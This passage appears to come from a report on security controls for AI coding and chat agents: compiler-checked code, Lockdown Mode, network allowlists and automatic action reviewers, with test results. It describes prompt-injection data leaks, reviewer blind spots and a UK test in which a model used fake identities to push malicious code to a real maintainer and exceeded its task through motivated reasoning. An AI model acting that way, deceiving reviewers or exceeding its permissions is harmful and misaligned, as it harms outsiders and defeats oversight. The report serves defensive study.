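| τ²-bench, airline | gpt-oss-120b | 43.8% | 45.2% |
| τ²-bench, airline | MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4% | 61.0% |
| τ²-bench, airline | DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8% | 58.6% |
| τ²-bench, retail | gpt-oss-120b | 53.3% | 57.0% |
| τ²-bench, retail | MiniMax M2.5 | 75.1% | 77.5% |
| τ²-bench, retail | DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.6% | 75.5% |
| SWE-bench Lite | MiniMax M2.5 | 43.3% | 41.7% |

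TACIT did slightly better in all six customer service comparisons. The researchers credit the types, which show the model exactly what each tool returns, and the compiler's error messages. On SWE-bench Lite, it solved five fewer of the 300 problems, perhaps because fixing software often involves shell commands that are awkward to express through TACIT's library.

The compiler rejected few programs. On τ²-bench, between 0.3% and 7.9% of them needed another attempt, depending on the model and the type of customer service. These programs needed between 1.1 and 1.4 retries on average. Many errors had nothing to do with security. For example, when writing prices, agents often forgot that the dollar sign has a special meaning in some Scala strings. Compiling usually takes less than a second, so most of the delay comes from the model writing a new version.

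The customer service tools returned their records as plain values, so these scores measure the effect of writing typed code but not the effect of working with hidden text. The AgentDojo results are better evidence of the second effect. A company would also have to describe its own tools in Scala. The descriptions for the airline and the shop took a few hundred lines each, about as long as the ones they replaced.

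### What a permitted program can still do

A program can pass every check in TACIT and still compare the wrong contracts, cancel the wrong booking or produce a false summary. Odersky and colleagues make a narrower claim for TACIT than VirtusLab, a software company that works with Scala, makes in its introduction *Safe Scala*. VirtusLab promises that a program will run safely once it has passed the compiler.

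The wrapper protects secrets from being read but not from being changed. An agent can wrap any text and write it over a protected file. The newer version has a setting that makes protected files read-only, but operators have to turn it on.

Timing can also reveal information, because a pure function may take longer for some texts than for others. An agent that measures the delay could learn one bit about the contents. TACIT does not try to prevent this. It now offers a time limit for each run, but according to the guide, the limit is a safeguard against programs that hang and should not be relied on for isolation.

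External commands are a larger gap, because the compiler has no control over what another program does once the Scala code starts it. A permitted command that displays files, for example, could return a protected file to the agent as ordinary text. TACIT has a strict mode that blocks many such commands, but the researchers recommend allowing only a few specific ones and running TACIT inside a sandbox. The sandbox would limit what external commands can reach, and the compiler would still control how information moves within the agent's own code.

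### LACUNA: permissions from the surrounding program

*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system from the same group that uses these checks inside a larger program. A developer writes an ordinary Scala program but leaves gaps, each with a description of the task and the type of result it needs. When the program reaches a gap, a model writes the missing code, and the compiler checks it as if the developer had written it there. The new code can use only the tools, data and capabilities available at that point, so the surrounding program defines the agent's permissions. If a file capability is available but a network capability is not, the agent can read the file but not send it anywhere. Rejected code has no effect. In one example, the model's code subtracts 50 from a balance of 100 and then returns text where the program needs a number, so the compiler rejects it and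 the balance stays at 100.

The added flexibility came with a lower success rate in tests. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, LACUNA solved 76.0% of 392 τ²-bench tasks, while an ordinary tool-calling agent solved 90.0%. That 14-point difference is large, though the paper calls the results "on par". On AgentDojo, eight attacks succeeded in 1,898 trials with two models. Zhao and colleagues note that an attacker can still misuse any capability that a gap legitimately has, and that the compiler cannot work out how few capabilities a task needs, so the developer has to decide that for every gap.

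## ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode and Codex's network rules: limiting where data can go

CaMeL and TACIT follow individual pieces of data through an agent's program, which requires a special interpreter or compiler. OpenAI uses a simpler limit in two products. Lockdown Mode, an optional setting in ChatGPT, blocks most of the ways data could leave a conversation. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can run under rules that list the internet addresses it may contact. Neither control depends on what the agent has read, so a request that contains a recipe is treated the same as one that contains a confidential contract.

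### How ordinary functions carry data out

When an agent fetches a web page, the site's server receives the requested address, and the site's owner can log it. If the agent composed the address after reading private material, the address may contain some of that material. Displaying an image hosted on another site carries the same risk, because the program must first request the image from that site.

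Connected apps are a more direct route. ChatGPT can use them to read and change records in other services, such as a calendar or a shared drive. Everyone who can open a record can see what ChatGPT writes there, and a calendar invitation also goes to the guests.

In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw of this general kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and files. An outsider could send an email that made Copilot reveal internal data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

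### What Lockdown Mode limits or switches off

OpenAI launched Lockdown Mode for organizations on 13 February 2026 and began offering it to personal accounts on 4 June. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) recommends it for people at unusual risk of attack, such as executives and security teams at prominent organizations, and describes it as unnecessary for most users. The current help page, OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, lists six changes:

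| Function | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | ChatGPT reads only stored copies of pages, and search results may be missing or out of date |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary answers or fetch them from the web, but users can still upload and generate them |
| Deep research, which compiles long reports from many sources | Off |
| Agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on websites | Off |
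| Canvas, a workspace for documents and code | Users cannot let code written there connect to the network |
| File downloads | ChatGPT cannot download files to analyze, but can still work on files the user uploads |

Cached browsing is the least disruptive of these limits. OpenAI keeps copies of web pages on its own network, and ChatGPT reads those instead of contacting the sites. If a prompt injection makes the model put private data in a web address, the request stays inside OpenAI's network and never reaches the attacker's server. This works only if a conversation can never cause OpenAI to fetch a fresh copy, because that would send the address out. The drawback is that users may see outdated prices and news.

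A stored copy cannot replace a live site where an agent has to log in or fill in a form. OpenAI switches off some functions completely because it cannot give strong deterministic guarantees about them. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* reports that turning on either Lockdown Mode or Developer Mode disables the other.

Lockdown Mode does not change memory, file uploads, conversation sharing, or whether OpenAI may train on a conversation. Users of personal accounts can turn the mode off for a single chat, for example to look up today's news. Memory could then carry details from a protected chat into the unprotected one.

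### Decisions about connected apps

For personal accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to outside services and changes made through apps when these conflict with its protections. ChatGPT's personal finance and shopping-agent features are also unavailable. In workspaces managed by organizations, administrators choose which apps members in Lockdown Mode can use and which actions each app allows. OpenAI left them this choice because some essential work depends on apps.

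Administrators apply the mode by assigning people to a Lockdown Mode role. If another role grants a function that this one restricts, the restriction wins. An app also cannot give a person access to a file that the person could not open in the original service. OpenAI advises administrators to weigh apps by the risk of each action:

| Action | OpenAI's rating | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Reading or writing through an untrusted app | High | The administrator has no good reason to trust whoever receives the data |
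| Writing through a trusted app, where outsiders may see the result | High | An attacker could read what the agent writes |
| Writing through a trusted app, where few people see the result | Medium | The protection depends on everyone who can see the change |
| Reading through a trusted app | Medium | The agent obtains sensitive data that could leave by another route |
| Reading from an index that administrators manage | Medium | Fewer requests go to outside services, but the index can still expose sensitive data |

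Suppose a company lets ChatGPT add comments to its project tracker. This action is medium-risk if only employees can read the comments, but high-risk if a supplier also has an account on the project. The administrator therefore has to know who can read each record, and somebody may invite the supplier months after the administrator approved the app. The public comment in the GitLost leak would have been a high-risk action under this scheme.

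### What Lockdown Mode does not prevent

OpenAI states that Lockdown Mode does not keep injected text out of a conversation. A stored web page or an uploaded file can still contain a prompt injection, and the model may follow it. For example, a supplier's contract could contain hidden instructions for ChatGPT to describe an unusual penalty clause as standard. No data would leave the conversation, but the user would get a false summary and might sign the contract.

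OpenAI also does not guarantee that Lockdown Mode will prevent all data leaks. It warns that risks remain from enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of functions and new techniques. Neither its announcement nor its help page gives test results, so the argument for the mode depends on its design.

Willison finds that design convincing. Lockdown Mode restricts the third of his conditions for data theft, a way to send data out. Because its rules are deterministic, an attacker gains nothing by making a request look innocent. This argument is strongest for functions that are completely off and weaker for apps in a managed workspace, where the protection depends on an administrator's judgement.

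Willison also infers from the mode's existence that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect users against determined attempts to steal data. OpenAI's announcement supports him, since the company concedes there that the industry's existing safeguards do not fully address the risks of some network features. ChatGPT does have other protections by default, including sandboxing, monitoring and checks against data theft through web addresses. Willison's inference does not show how often such attempts would succeed.

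OpenAI and The Next Web disagree about who should use the mode. The Next Web thinks it is worth the lost features for anyone who handles sensitive data in ChatGPT, a much larger group than executives and security teams. That advice is reasonable for people who rarely use agent mode or deep research, because they lose little. People who rely on those functions for public material may do better to turn the mode on only for private work.

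### OpenAI's own rules for Codex

Lockdown Mode does not affect Codex's network access, so a developer who turns it on in ChatGPT still has to restrict Codex separately. A coding agent often has good reasons to use the internet, such as reading documentation. OpenAI labels Codex's internet setting "Elevated Risk", and the settings screen lets developers limit which domains the agent can contact and which kinds of request it can send.

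OpenAI (2026) describes the stricter arrangement it uses for its own staff in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*. A network proxy, a program that network requests pass through, sorts destinations into three groups:

| Destination | Treatment | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | Codex connects without asking | OpenAI's own domains and a Microsoft login page |
| Unwanted | The proxy blocks the connection | Pastebin, a site where anyone can publish text |
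| Unfamiliar | Codex needs approval | Any domain on neither list |

For web searches, Codex uses OpenAI's cache, as ChatGPT does in Lockdown Mode. Administrators set these requirements centrally, and employees cannot override them. Codex can log each connection that the proxy allows or refuses. OpenAI uses these logs to investigate unusual activity and find rules that interrupt people too often.

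Unlike a plain allowlist, OpenAI's rules let Codex connect to a site that nobody anticipated if the connection is approved. The approver must judge whether the connection is safe, and may be Codex's automatic reviewer instead of a person, since OpenAI uses that reviewer for requests that cross the sandbox boundary. Sites that OpenAI has already put on the blocked list don't require this judgement.

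Codex can contact more than the network lists describe, because a separate set of rules lets some common commands run outside the sandbox without approval, including one that displays GitHub pull requests. Anyone working out where Codex could send data needs to check both the lists and these rules.

### Why an allowed address can still carry data out

An allowlist entry identifies a service, but not the account that receives the data or the people who can read it there. A company and an attacker may both have accounts on the same code-hosting site. If an agent posts private text there, the network filter detects only a connection to an approved address. GitHub's firewall for Agentic Workflows has the same limitation, and in the GitLost leak the private file appeared on GitHub itself.

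Broad entries make this worse. OpenAI's example configuration allows every address that ends in openai.com, which is fairly safe because OpenAI controls all of them. The same kind of entry for a hosting company could cover thousands of sites run by its customers, including an attacker's.

A developer can also restrict Codex to read-only requests. The agent then loses most ways of publishing text, but the server still receives the address of every page the agent requests, and an address can contain data. A cache solves this problem for public pages, but it can't help when the agent has to write to a service, such as by posting a comment or uploading a file. For those tasks, the agent's credential or a check on each call has to limit where the agent can write, for example to one repository or one recipient.

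### The UK test with open internet access

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents far more network access than OpenAI gives Codex. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise in which seven models had to solve a challenge in a simulated network, such as finding a protected piece of data. To measure the models' full capabilities, AISI switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous cyber activity and gave the agents open internet access, which they needed to download tools.

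In 10 of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organizations outside the exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused harm, but it judged that several came close, because human vigilance rather than a technical barrier had prevented the damage.

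The harmful actions went through the internet connection that AISI had permitted, and the agents did not break out of their sandbox. AISI had isolated the test machines from its other systems, and no agent tried to attack those systems. An allowlist would have blocked some destinations, but if it had included GitHub, the agent could still have reached the project. GitHub also connected runs that AISI had meant to keep separate, because one agent left public messages and reusable accounts there and later agents found them.

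AISI accepts that its own choices contributed. In some runs, a faulty task description led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed, but agents also exceeded their task in runs with correct instructions. Nobody had explicitly told the agents not to use the internet against outsiders. AISI's general security monitoring detected the unusual traffic on 28 July, but the exercise had no live monitoring of its own to stop an action in progress.

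Anthropic and AISI published separate analyses of the models' behaviour on 23 October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions affected real people and organizations in nine of its 43 runs. Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

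AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) replayed the incident in a simulation without internet access. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample they observed, even though it usually answered, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples. They conclude that the model probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning it used invalid arguments to decide that its target was simulated and the attack therefore acceptable. They caution that much of their evidence comes from the model's written reasoning and answers, which may not be accurate.

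They then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples, compared with 32% for GPT-6 Astra, 8% or less for four other models, and 0% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5. When Mythos 5 did not complete an attack, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles. GPT-5.5's reasoning did too, so its score of zero may not hold where an attack is easier. This is a good argument for network limits, because a model that stops only at obstacles will go further with open access.

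Anthropic's newer models attacked much less. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the change. Järviniemi and colleagues could not separate the two, because the newer models also suspected an alignment test much more often. A network restriction is useful under either explanation. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) likewise argues that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

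AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and reassessing how it designs its tests. Staff must now justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default.

Live monitoring can stop an action that the network rules allow, but a monitor that relies on the agent's reasoning can miss a violation if that reasoning falsely justifies it. Järviniemi and colleagues cite another incident, at Anthropic, in which Mythos 5 exceeded its task. Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged the incident, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

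## Claude Code and Codex: from human approval to automatic review

Codex's network rules cover only connections, but a coding agent also runs commands, edits files and uses other programs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user for approval before almost every step that could change something. A developer may get dozens or hundreds of these requests a day. Many people start approving them without reading them, a habit called approval fatigue. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI moved most of these decisions to automatic reviewers.

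Anthropic described auto mode, its version of automatic review for Claude Code, in March. OpenAI released its own reviewer for Codex, called Auto-review, in April. Anthropic then announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that new sessions on three of its subscription plans would use auto mode from 14 August. According to the current edition of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, recent versions of Claude Code start every interactive session in a terminal or VS Code in auto mode, unless someone has changed the settings.

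### How Claude Code decides

Claude Code first applies fixed rules that users and administrators write. Ordinary software, not the model, enforces these rules. Each rule names a tool, and often the start of a command, and denies the action, requires a person's approval or allows it. Anthropic explains that Claude Code checks deny rules first, then approval rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. If a company denies every command of Amazon's cloud program, a developer's rule allowing one of them has no effect.

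In auto mode, an action goes through up to four steps:

1. If a rule matches the action, Claude Code follows the rule.
2. If no rule matches, Claude Code allows actions that only read, and edits to files in the project folder. Edits to a few protected locations, such as the agent's own settings, go to the reviewer instead.
3. The reviewer decides on everything else, including shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project.
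4. If the reviewer blocks the action, the agent looks for a safer method or asks the user.

The reviewer works in two stages. First, a model quickly decides whether to allow an action, with a bias towards blocking. If it decides to block, the model reviews the same action again, this time with written reasoning, and the second decision replaces the first.

Anthropic's March 2026 engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. Leaving out the explanations prevents the agent from talking the reviewer into a bad decision. This would help with a model like Mythos 5, whose invalid reasoning in the UK test made its attacks look acceptable. Leaving out tool results keeps an injection on a web page from reaching the reviewer directly. A separate filter scans those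 results and warns the agent about suspicious text.

The reviewer also loses useful information this way. If an agent tries to cancel job abc123, which the user never mentioned, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent looked up the ID or invented it. Anthropic accepted this drawback, partly because its reviewer did worse at detecting unauthorized actions when it could read everything.

Claude Code also reviews work that an agent delegates. A sub-agent receives the main agent's instruction as if a user had written it, so any task looks authorized within the sub-agent's conversation. The same confusion caused boundary laundering between CaMeL agents. The reviewer therefore checks the task before the sub-agent starts, each action while it works, and its full history at the end. If the final check finds a problem, the main agent still gets the results, with a warning.

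### When the reviewer keeps refusing

After auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, it pauses and Claude Code asks the user for approval. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the action. Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks, so the limit of 20 covers an agent that mixes dangerous requests with harmless ones.

An automated pipeline may have no user to ask. In March, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached either limit. According to a later edition of Anthropic's guide, the blocked action does not run but the agent keeps working. This response is weaker because an agent under an attacker's influence could keep trying.

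For pipelines, Claude Code has a stricter mode called dontAsk, which denies anything that would normally need a person's approval. Someone has to list the permitted commands in advance, so the mode suits a job that runs the same tests every night. It would work poorly for an open-ended task, because the agent could not take any step that nobody had foreseen.

### Actions the reviewer never approves

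Anthropic gives the reviewer a list of "hard denies", actions the reviewer must block even if the user asks for them. The built-in entry covers sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

Most other prohibitions, such as those on deploying to production or force-pushing (which overwrites a project's shared history), are "soft denies" that a written exception or a specific request can lift. Anthropic explains that asking the agent to clean up a repository does not authorize a force-push, but asking it to force-push a particular branch does.

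Hard denies are not guaranteed to block an action. A model interprets their plain-English wording, so the built-in entry against sending private data out works only if the reviewing model recognizes that an action would do so. An administrator can also delete that entry by accident by writing a new list without the defaults. For actions that must never run, Anthropic recommends an ordinary deny rule in centrally managed settings, which takes effect before the action reaches the reviewer.

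Soft denies are even weaker as company policy, because a developer can add a personal exception that overrides the company's entry. If a user writes "don't push" in the conversation, the reviewer should block every push until the user withdraws the instruction. But the instruction may disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space.

### How Codex decides

By default, Codex runs in a sandbox, where it can read files, edit files in a chosen folder and run local commands in that folder, without network access. OpenAI's guide *Auto-review* explains that these actions need no approval. The agent must ask only before crossing the sandbox boundary, for example to reach a website or edit a file outside the folder. A user can answer these requests or let the Auto-review feature do so.

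Auto-review changes only who answers the agent's approval requests and gives the agent no new permissions. The reviewer is another Codex agent with its own instructions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) argues for keeping the reviewer separate from the main agent because the main agent is under pressure to finish its task and may treat a boundary as another obstacle.

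Unlike Anthropic's reviewer, OpenAI's can read tool results and look up missing facts itself, so it could check where the number abc123 came from. But an injection in a tool result can also reach the reviewer. Neither company lets its reviewer read the agent's private reasoning.

When the reviewer refuses an action, it gives a reason, and Codex tells the agent not to use a workaround to get the same result. Codex stops the current turn after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can approve one retry of a refused action, but the reviewer checks the retry too and may still refuse it if its policy does not let users overrule that kind of decision.

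The table compares how the two systems treat some ordinary requests. It assumes default settings, with no custom rules except where stated.

| Proposed action | Claude Code in auto mode | Codex with Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a source file in the project | Runs without review | Runs without review |
| Run the project's tests, with an allow rule for that exact command | Runs without review | Runs without review |
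| Delete files in the project with a shell command | Reviewer decides | Runs without review |
| Edit a file outside the project | Reviewer decides | Reviewer decides |
| Fetch data from an unfamiliar website | Reviewer decides | Reviewer decides |
| Upload private code to a public site | Reviewer should block, even if the user asked | Reviewer should block under the default policy |

The difference over deletion matters because a sandbox limits where an agent can do damage but not whether the damage is permanent. An agent can destroy work inside the project folder that the developer has not saved a copy of. Codex treats such deletions as routine. In Claude Code, the command is sent to the reviewer, and for some destructive commands the program first checks whether the folder contains unsaved changes and includes the result.

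Codex offers more protection when the agent makes no request, because its sandbox still blocks access to the network and the rest of the computer. Claude Code can also run commands in a sandbox, but auto mode does not require one. Without a sandbox, a mistaken approval lets a command use whatever access the developer's account has.

### Allow rules that cover almost everything

People who tire of approving commands can write a rule that allows some of them automatically. A rule can be as narrow as one exact test command, but a rule that allows every command starting with "python" permits nearly anything, because Python can run any program the agent writes, including one that deletes files or sends them to another computer.

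Such rules are common. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules allowing interpreters such as Python, which permit nearly as much. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff let Codex run every Python command outside the sandbox. One person had allowed a command that starts a second Codex agent without restrictions.

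In auto mode, Claude Code suspends the broadest rules, so those commands go to the reviewer, and restores the rules when the user leaves the mode. Narrow rules still apply, and even these can let a harmful command through if the command contains an option that the rule's author did not expect. Users can close this gap with a setting that sends almost all shell commands to the reviewer, but they must then wait for each decision. OpenAI advises Codex users to write precise rules because broad ones often remove the boundary that Auto-review is meant to guard.

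Turning off all checks is riskier still. In July, OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026), reported that this happened most often when people ran Codex with full access and without a sandbox or Auto-review. The model had tried to set up a temporary folder and deleted the user's home folder by mistake. For users who would otherwise have no review, even an imperfect automatic reviewer is an improvement.

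### Do users read what they approve?

Anthropic's August article reports that users approve 97% of permission requests in Claude Code, up from the 93% reported in its March post. But they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting a task. Anthropic concludes that many people approve individual commands by reflex but pay attention to plans.

Neither figure establishes this on its own. Most commands are harmless, so a careful reader would also approve nearly all of them. OpenAI's reviewer approves about 99% of requests, and fatigue doesn't explain that rate. Rejecting a plan also means something different from rejecting a command. People use Claude Code's "keep planning" option to ask for changes, so many of the 39% may just have wanted a different design.

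To test whether people notice dangerous permission requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers worked with a coding agent in a prepared environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Approving the request had no harmful effect.

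Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped the command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). People stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. The reviewer's block rate did not change with session length.

This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue cannot explain most of the failures, because even early in a session people missed about five of every six dangerous commands. Some may not have understood the commands, and others may never have read the requests.

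### What a human would add to the reviewer

Anthropic also reported that, in the same experiment, the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers blocked six that the reviewer allowed. Both therefore blocked 137 commands, out of 143 blocked by testers and 937 blocked by the reviewer. Neither blocked the remaining 110.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
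| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If each command had needed approval from both a person and the reviewer, 943 would have been blocked, six more than with the reviewer alone. This would have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0% to 89.6%, but somebody would have had to answer every request in every session.

The testers were also least useful where the reviewer failed, catching only six of the 116 commands it missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the reviewer's, they should have caught 13.6% of those commands, or about 16. The commands were apparently harder for people too.

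The result depends heavily on how a system combines the two decisions. If testers could have overruled the reviewer's blocks and had answered as they did in the study, they would have let 800 of the 937 blocked commands run. People would probably take more care after seeing that a reviewer had objected, but the study did not test this. The same uncertainty applies to Claude Code's return to manual approval after repeated blocks, because it hands decisions back to people when the agent's requests look most suspicious.

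### Limits of the experiment

The testers were working on someone else's code in a test environment, so a deleted database would not have harmed them. A developer whose own project is at risk may read more carefully and would know which files matter. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

The study also used clearly dangerous commands. Many real mistakes are less obvious, such as deleting a folder that looks temporary but holds the only copy of some results. The 89% figure does not show how the reviewer handles such mistakes, which are also where the project's owner has the greatest advantage over a paid tester.

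The number of actions matters as well as the error rate. Testers let through 910 dangerous commands, while the reviewer let through 116, about one-eighth as many. But auto mode lets agents work for hours without stopping, so they take more actions. If an unattended agent proposed more than eight times as many dangerous commands as a supervised one, more would get through. Such a large increase seems unlikely, because according to Anthropic, auto mode users completed only about 25% more code changes at companies that adopted it.

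These limits make the exact percentages a poor guide to ordinary work, but they hardly weaken the main finding, because the gap between the testers' 14% and the reviewer's 89% is so wide. If professional developers caught three times as many dangerous commands in their own projects as the testers did, the reviewer would still catch more than twice as many as the developers.

### Flagged sessions from real use

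Anthropic also compared the two methods in real sessions from May and June 2026. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share their data, and Anthropic's safety software had already flagged them for checking. A model graded how severe any harm was in each session and how clearly the user had requested the action. A severity score of seven out of ten meant damage such as deleting records from a live database.

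Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode involved harm at least this severe that the user had not explicitly requested. Manual sessions also had higher rates of such harm at every other severity level Anthropic checked.

This comparison involves real projects, unlike the experiment, but it is weaker evidence about whether the mode caused the difference. Users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. If the safety software flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the share of flagged sessions with serious harm would fall even if the mode prevented no harm. Rates for all sessions, with similar tasks in both groups, would be better evidence.

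### Tests by Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs

Anthropic worked with Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI safety, to look for attacks that auto mode would miss. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of the successful ones. Anthropic then gave the reviewer more information, including whether a repository was public and whether the project had unsaved changes.

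Apollo repeated the test with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The improved reviewer caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The unseen attacks give better evidence because Anthropic could have fitted its changes to the attacks it had received. The attacks were deliberately difficult, so the 7% does not predict how often the reviewer fails in daily use.

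Anthropic also paid another company, Trajectory Labs, to compare Claude Code with Codex. Trajectory Labs prepared 72 prompt injection scenarios and ran each ten times, for 720 attempts. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as financial fraud or the theft of sensitive data.

| Agent | Checks in use | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% |
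| Anthropic's latest models, on average | None | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | None (full access) | 19.03% |

For Codex, the percentages correspond to 137 successful attacks without the sandbox and Auto-review and 42 with them, a reduction of about two thirds. Anthropic's models resisted almost every attack even without a reviewer, so the zero in the first row is mostly evidence about the models and gives little information about what auto mode adds.

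The comparison with OpenAI is also out of date. Trajectory Labs tested the versions available on 17 July, and Anthropic notes that OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the results appeared. The test used Trajectory Labs' own browser connection, without the protections in either company's browser extension. The attackers had refined their injections against an older Claude model, which gave Anthropic's models no obvious advantage. Still, Anthropic commissioned the test and published it while promoting auto mode, so an independent repeat with current versions would be stronger evidence.

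### Earlier miss rates

Anthropic's March post reports less favorable results from tests of an earlier reviewer. The researchers used 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, such as by using a credential it happened to find, and 1,000 generated attempts to send private data out. To measure unnecessary blocks, they used 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic's staff.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
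|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real unauthorized actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes auto mode usable because it cut the number of ordinary actions wrongly blocked from about 850 of the 10,000 to about 40. But it also approved some dangerous actions that the first stage had correctly stopped, so more than twice as many real unauthorized actions got through as with the first stage alone.

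The sample has only 52 cases, and 17% of that is about nine. But the cases came from real work, where the agent was trying to help and its action looked reasonable, so they may be closer to everyday mistakes than the clearly dangerous commands in the August experiment. Anthropic has not published a newer result for the same cases, so the later miss rates of 11% and 7% do not show how much the reviewer has improved on them.

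In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, if a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change and the agent decided to overwrite the project's history, the reviewer might count the general request as permission for that specific action. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the reviewer's instructions but found no version that did more good than harm.

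Anthropic therefore gave different advice to different users. The reviewer was a large improvement for people who had been skipping all checks, but the company wrote that it was "arguably a regression" for people who read every request carefully. The August experiment suggests that few people read requests that carefully, but the March advice still makes sense for those who do.

### OpenAI's results

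Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval. They illustrate this with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI:

| Outcome | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox, with no review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Refused, and Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Refused, and Codex asked the user | 3 |

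With manual approval, the user would have had to answer 720 requests instead of three. Because of the sandbox, almost 93% of the actions need no decision. These proportions will vary with the sandbox settings and the type of work.

In a sample of real traffic, Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved. OpenAI reasonably uses this figure to measure convenience, but it would be a poor measure of accuracy because users may have approved some actions that should have been refused. Trębacz and colleagues themselves list tired or inexperienced users as a reason for replacing manual approval.

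The safety tests used mostly artificial cases, because dangerous actions are rare in OpenAI's normal traffic:

| Test | Correctly refused |
|---|---|
| The agent goes too far on its own, for example by weakening security or deleting data | 90.3% |
| An injection makes the agent run hostile code, leak secrets or upload data | 99.3% |
| A difficult set of longer sessions, counted as caught if the reviewer refuses any action | 96.1% |

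The score for injections falls to 90.2% when the test also includes destructive deletion and data tampering. OpenAI says that most of the additional misses were not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed with the reviewer. The lower figure still matters to anyone mainly worried about deletion.

Both companies' automatic reviewers had more trouble with a helpful agent that exceeded its instructions than with one that tried to leak data. A leak has a recognizable form, such as a password going to an unknown website. To judge whether a deletion exceeds the user's instructions, the reviewer has to infer from a few messages what the user wanted.

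OpenAI does not expect systems like Auto-review to provide deterministic security guarantees, and its testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. A model that deliberately hid its aims could also write a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox, where its actions are not reviewed.

### Keeping a person for irreversible changes

An automatic reviewer that misses one dangerous action in ten can be good enough when someone can undo the result, as a developer can with a bad edit. But nobody can restore a deleted database that has no backup, or recall customer records after they reach a stranger. For high-stakes changes to production systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves.

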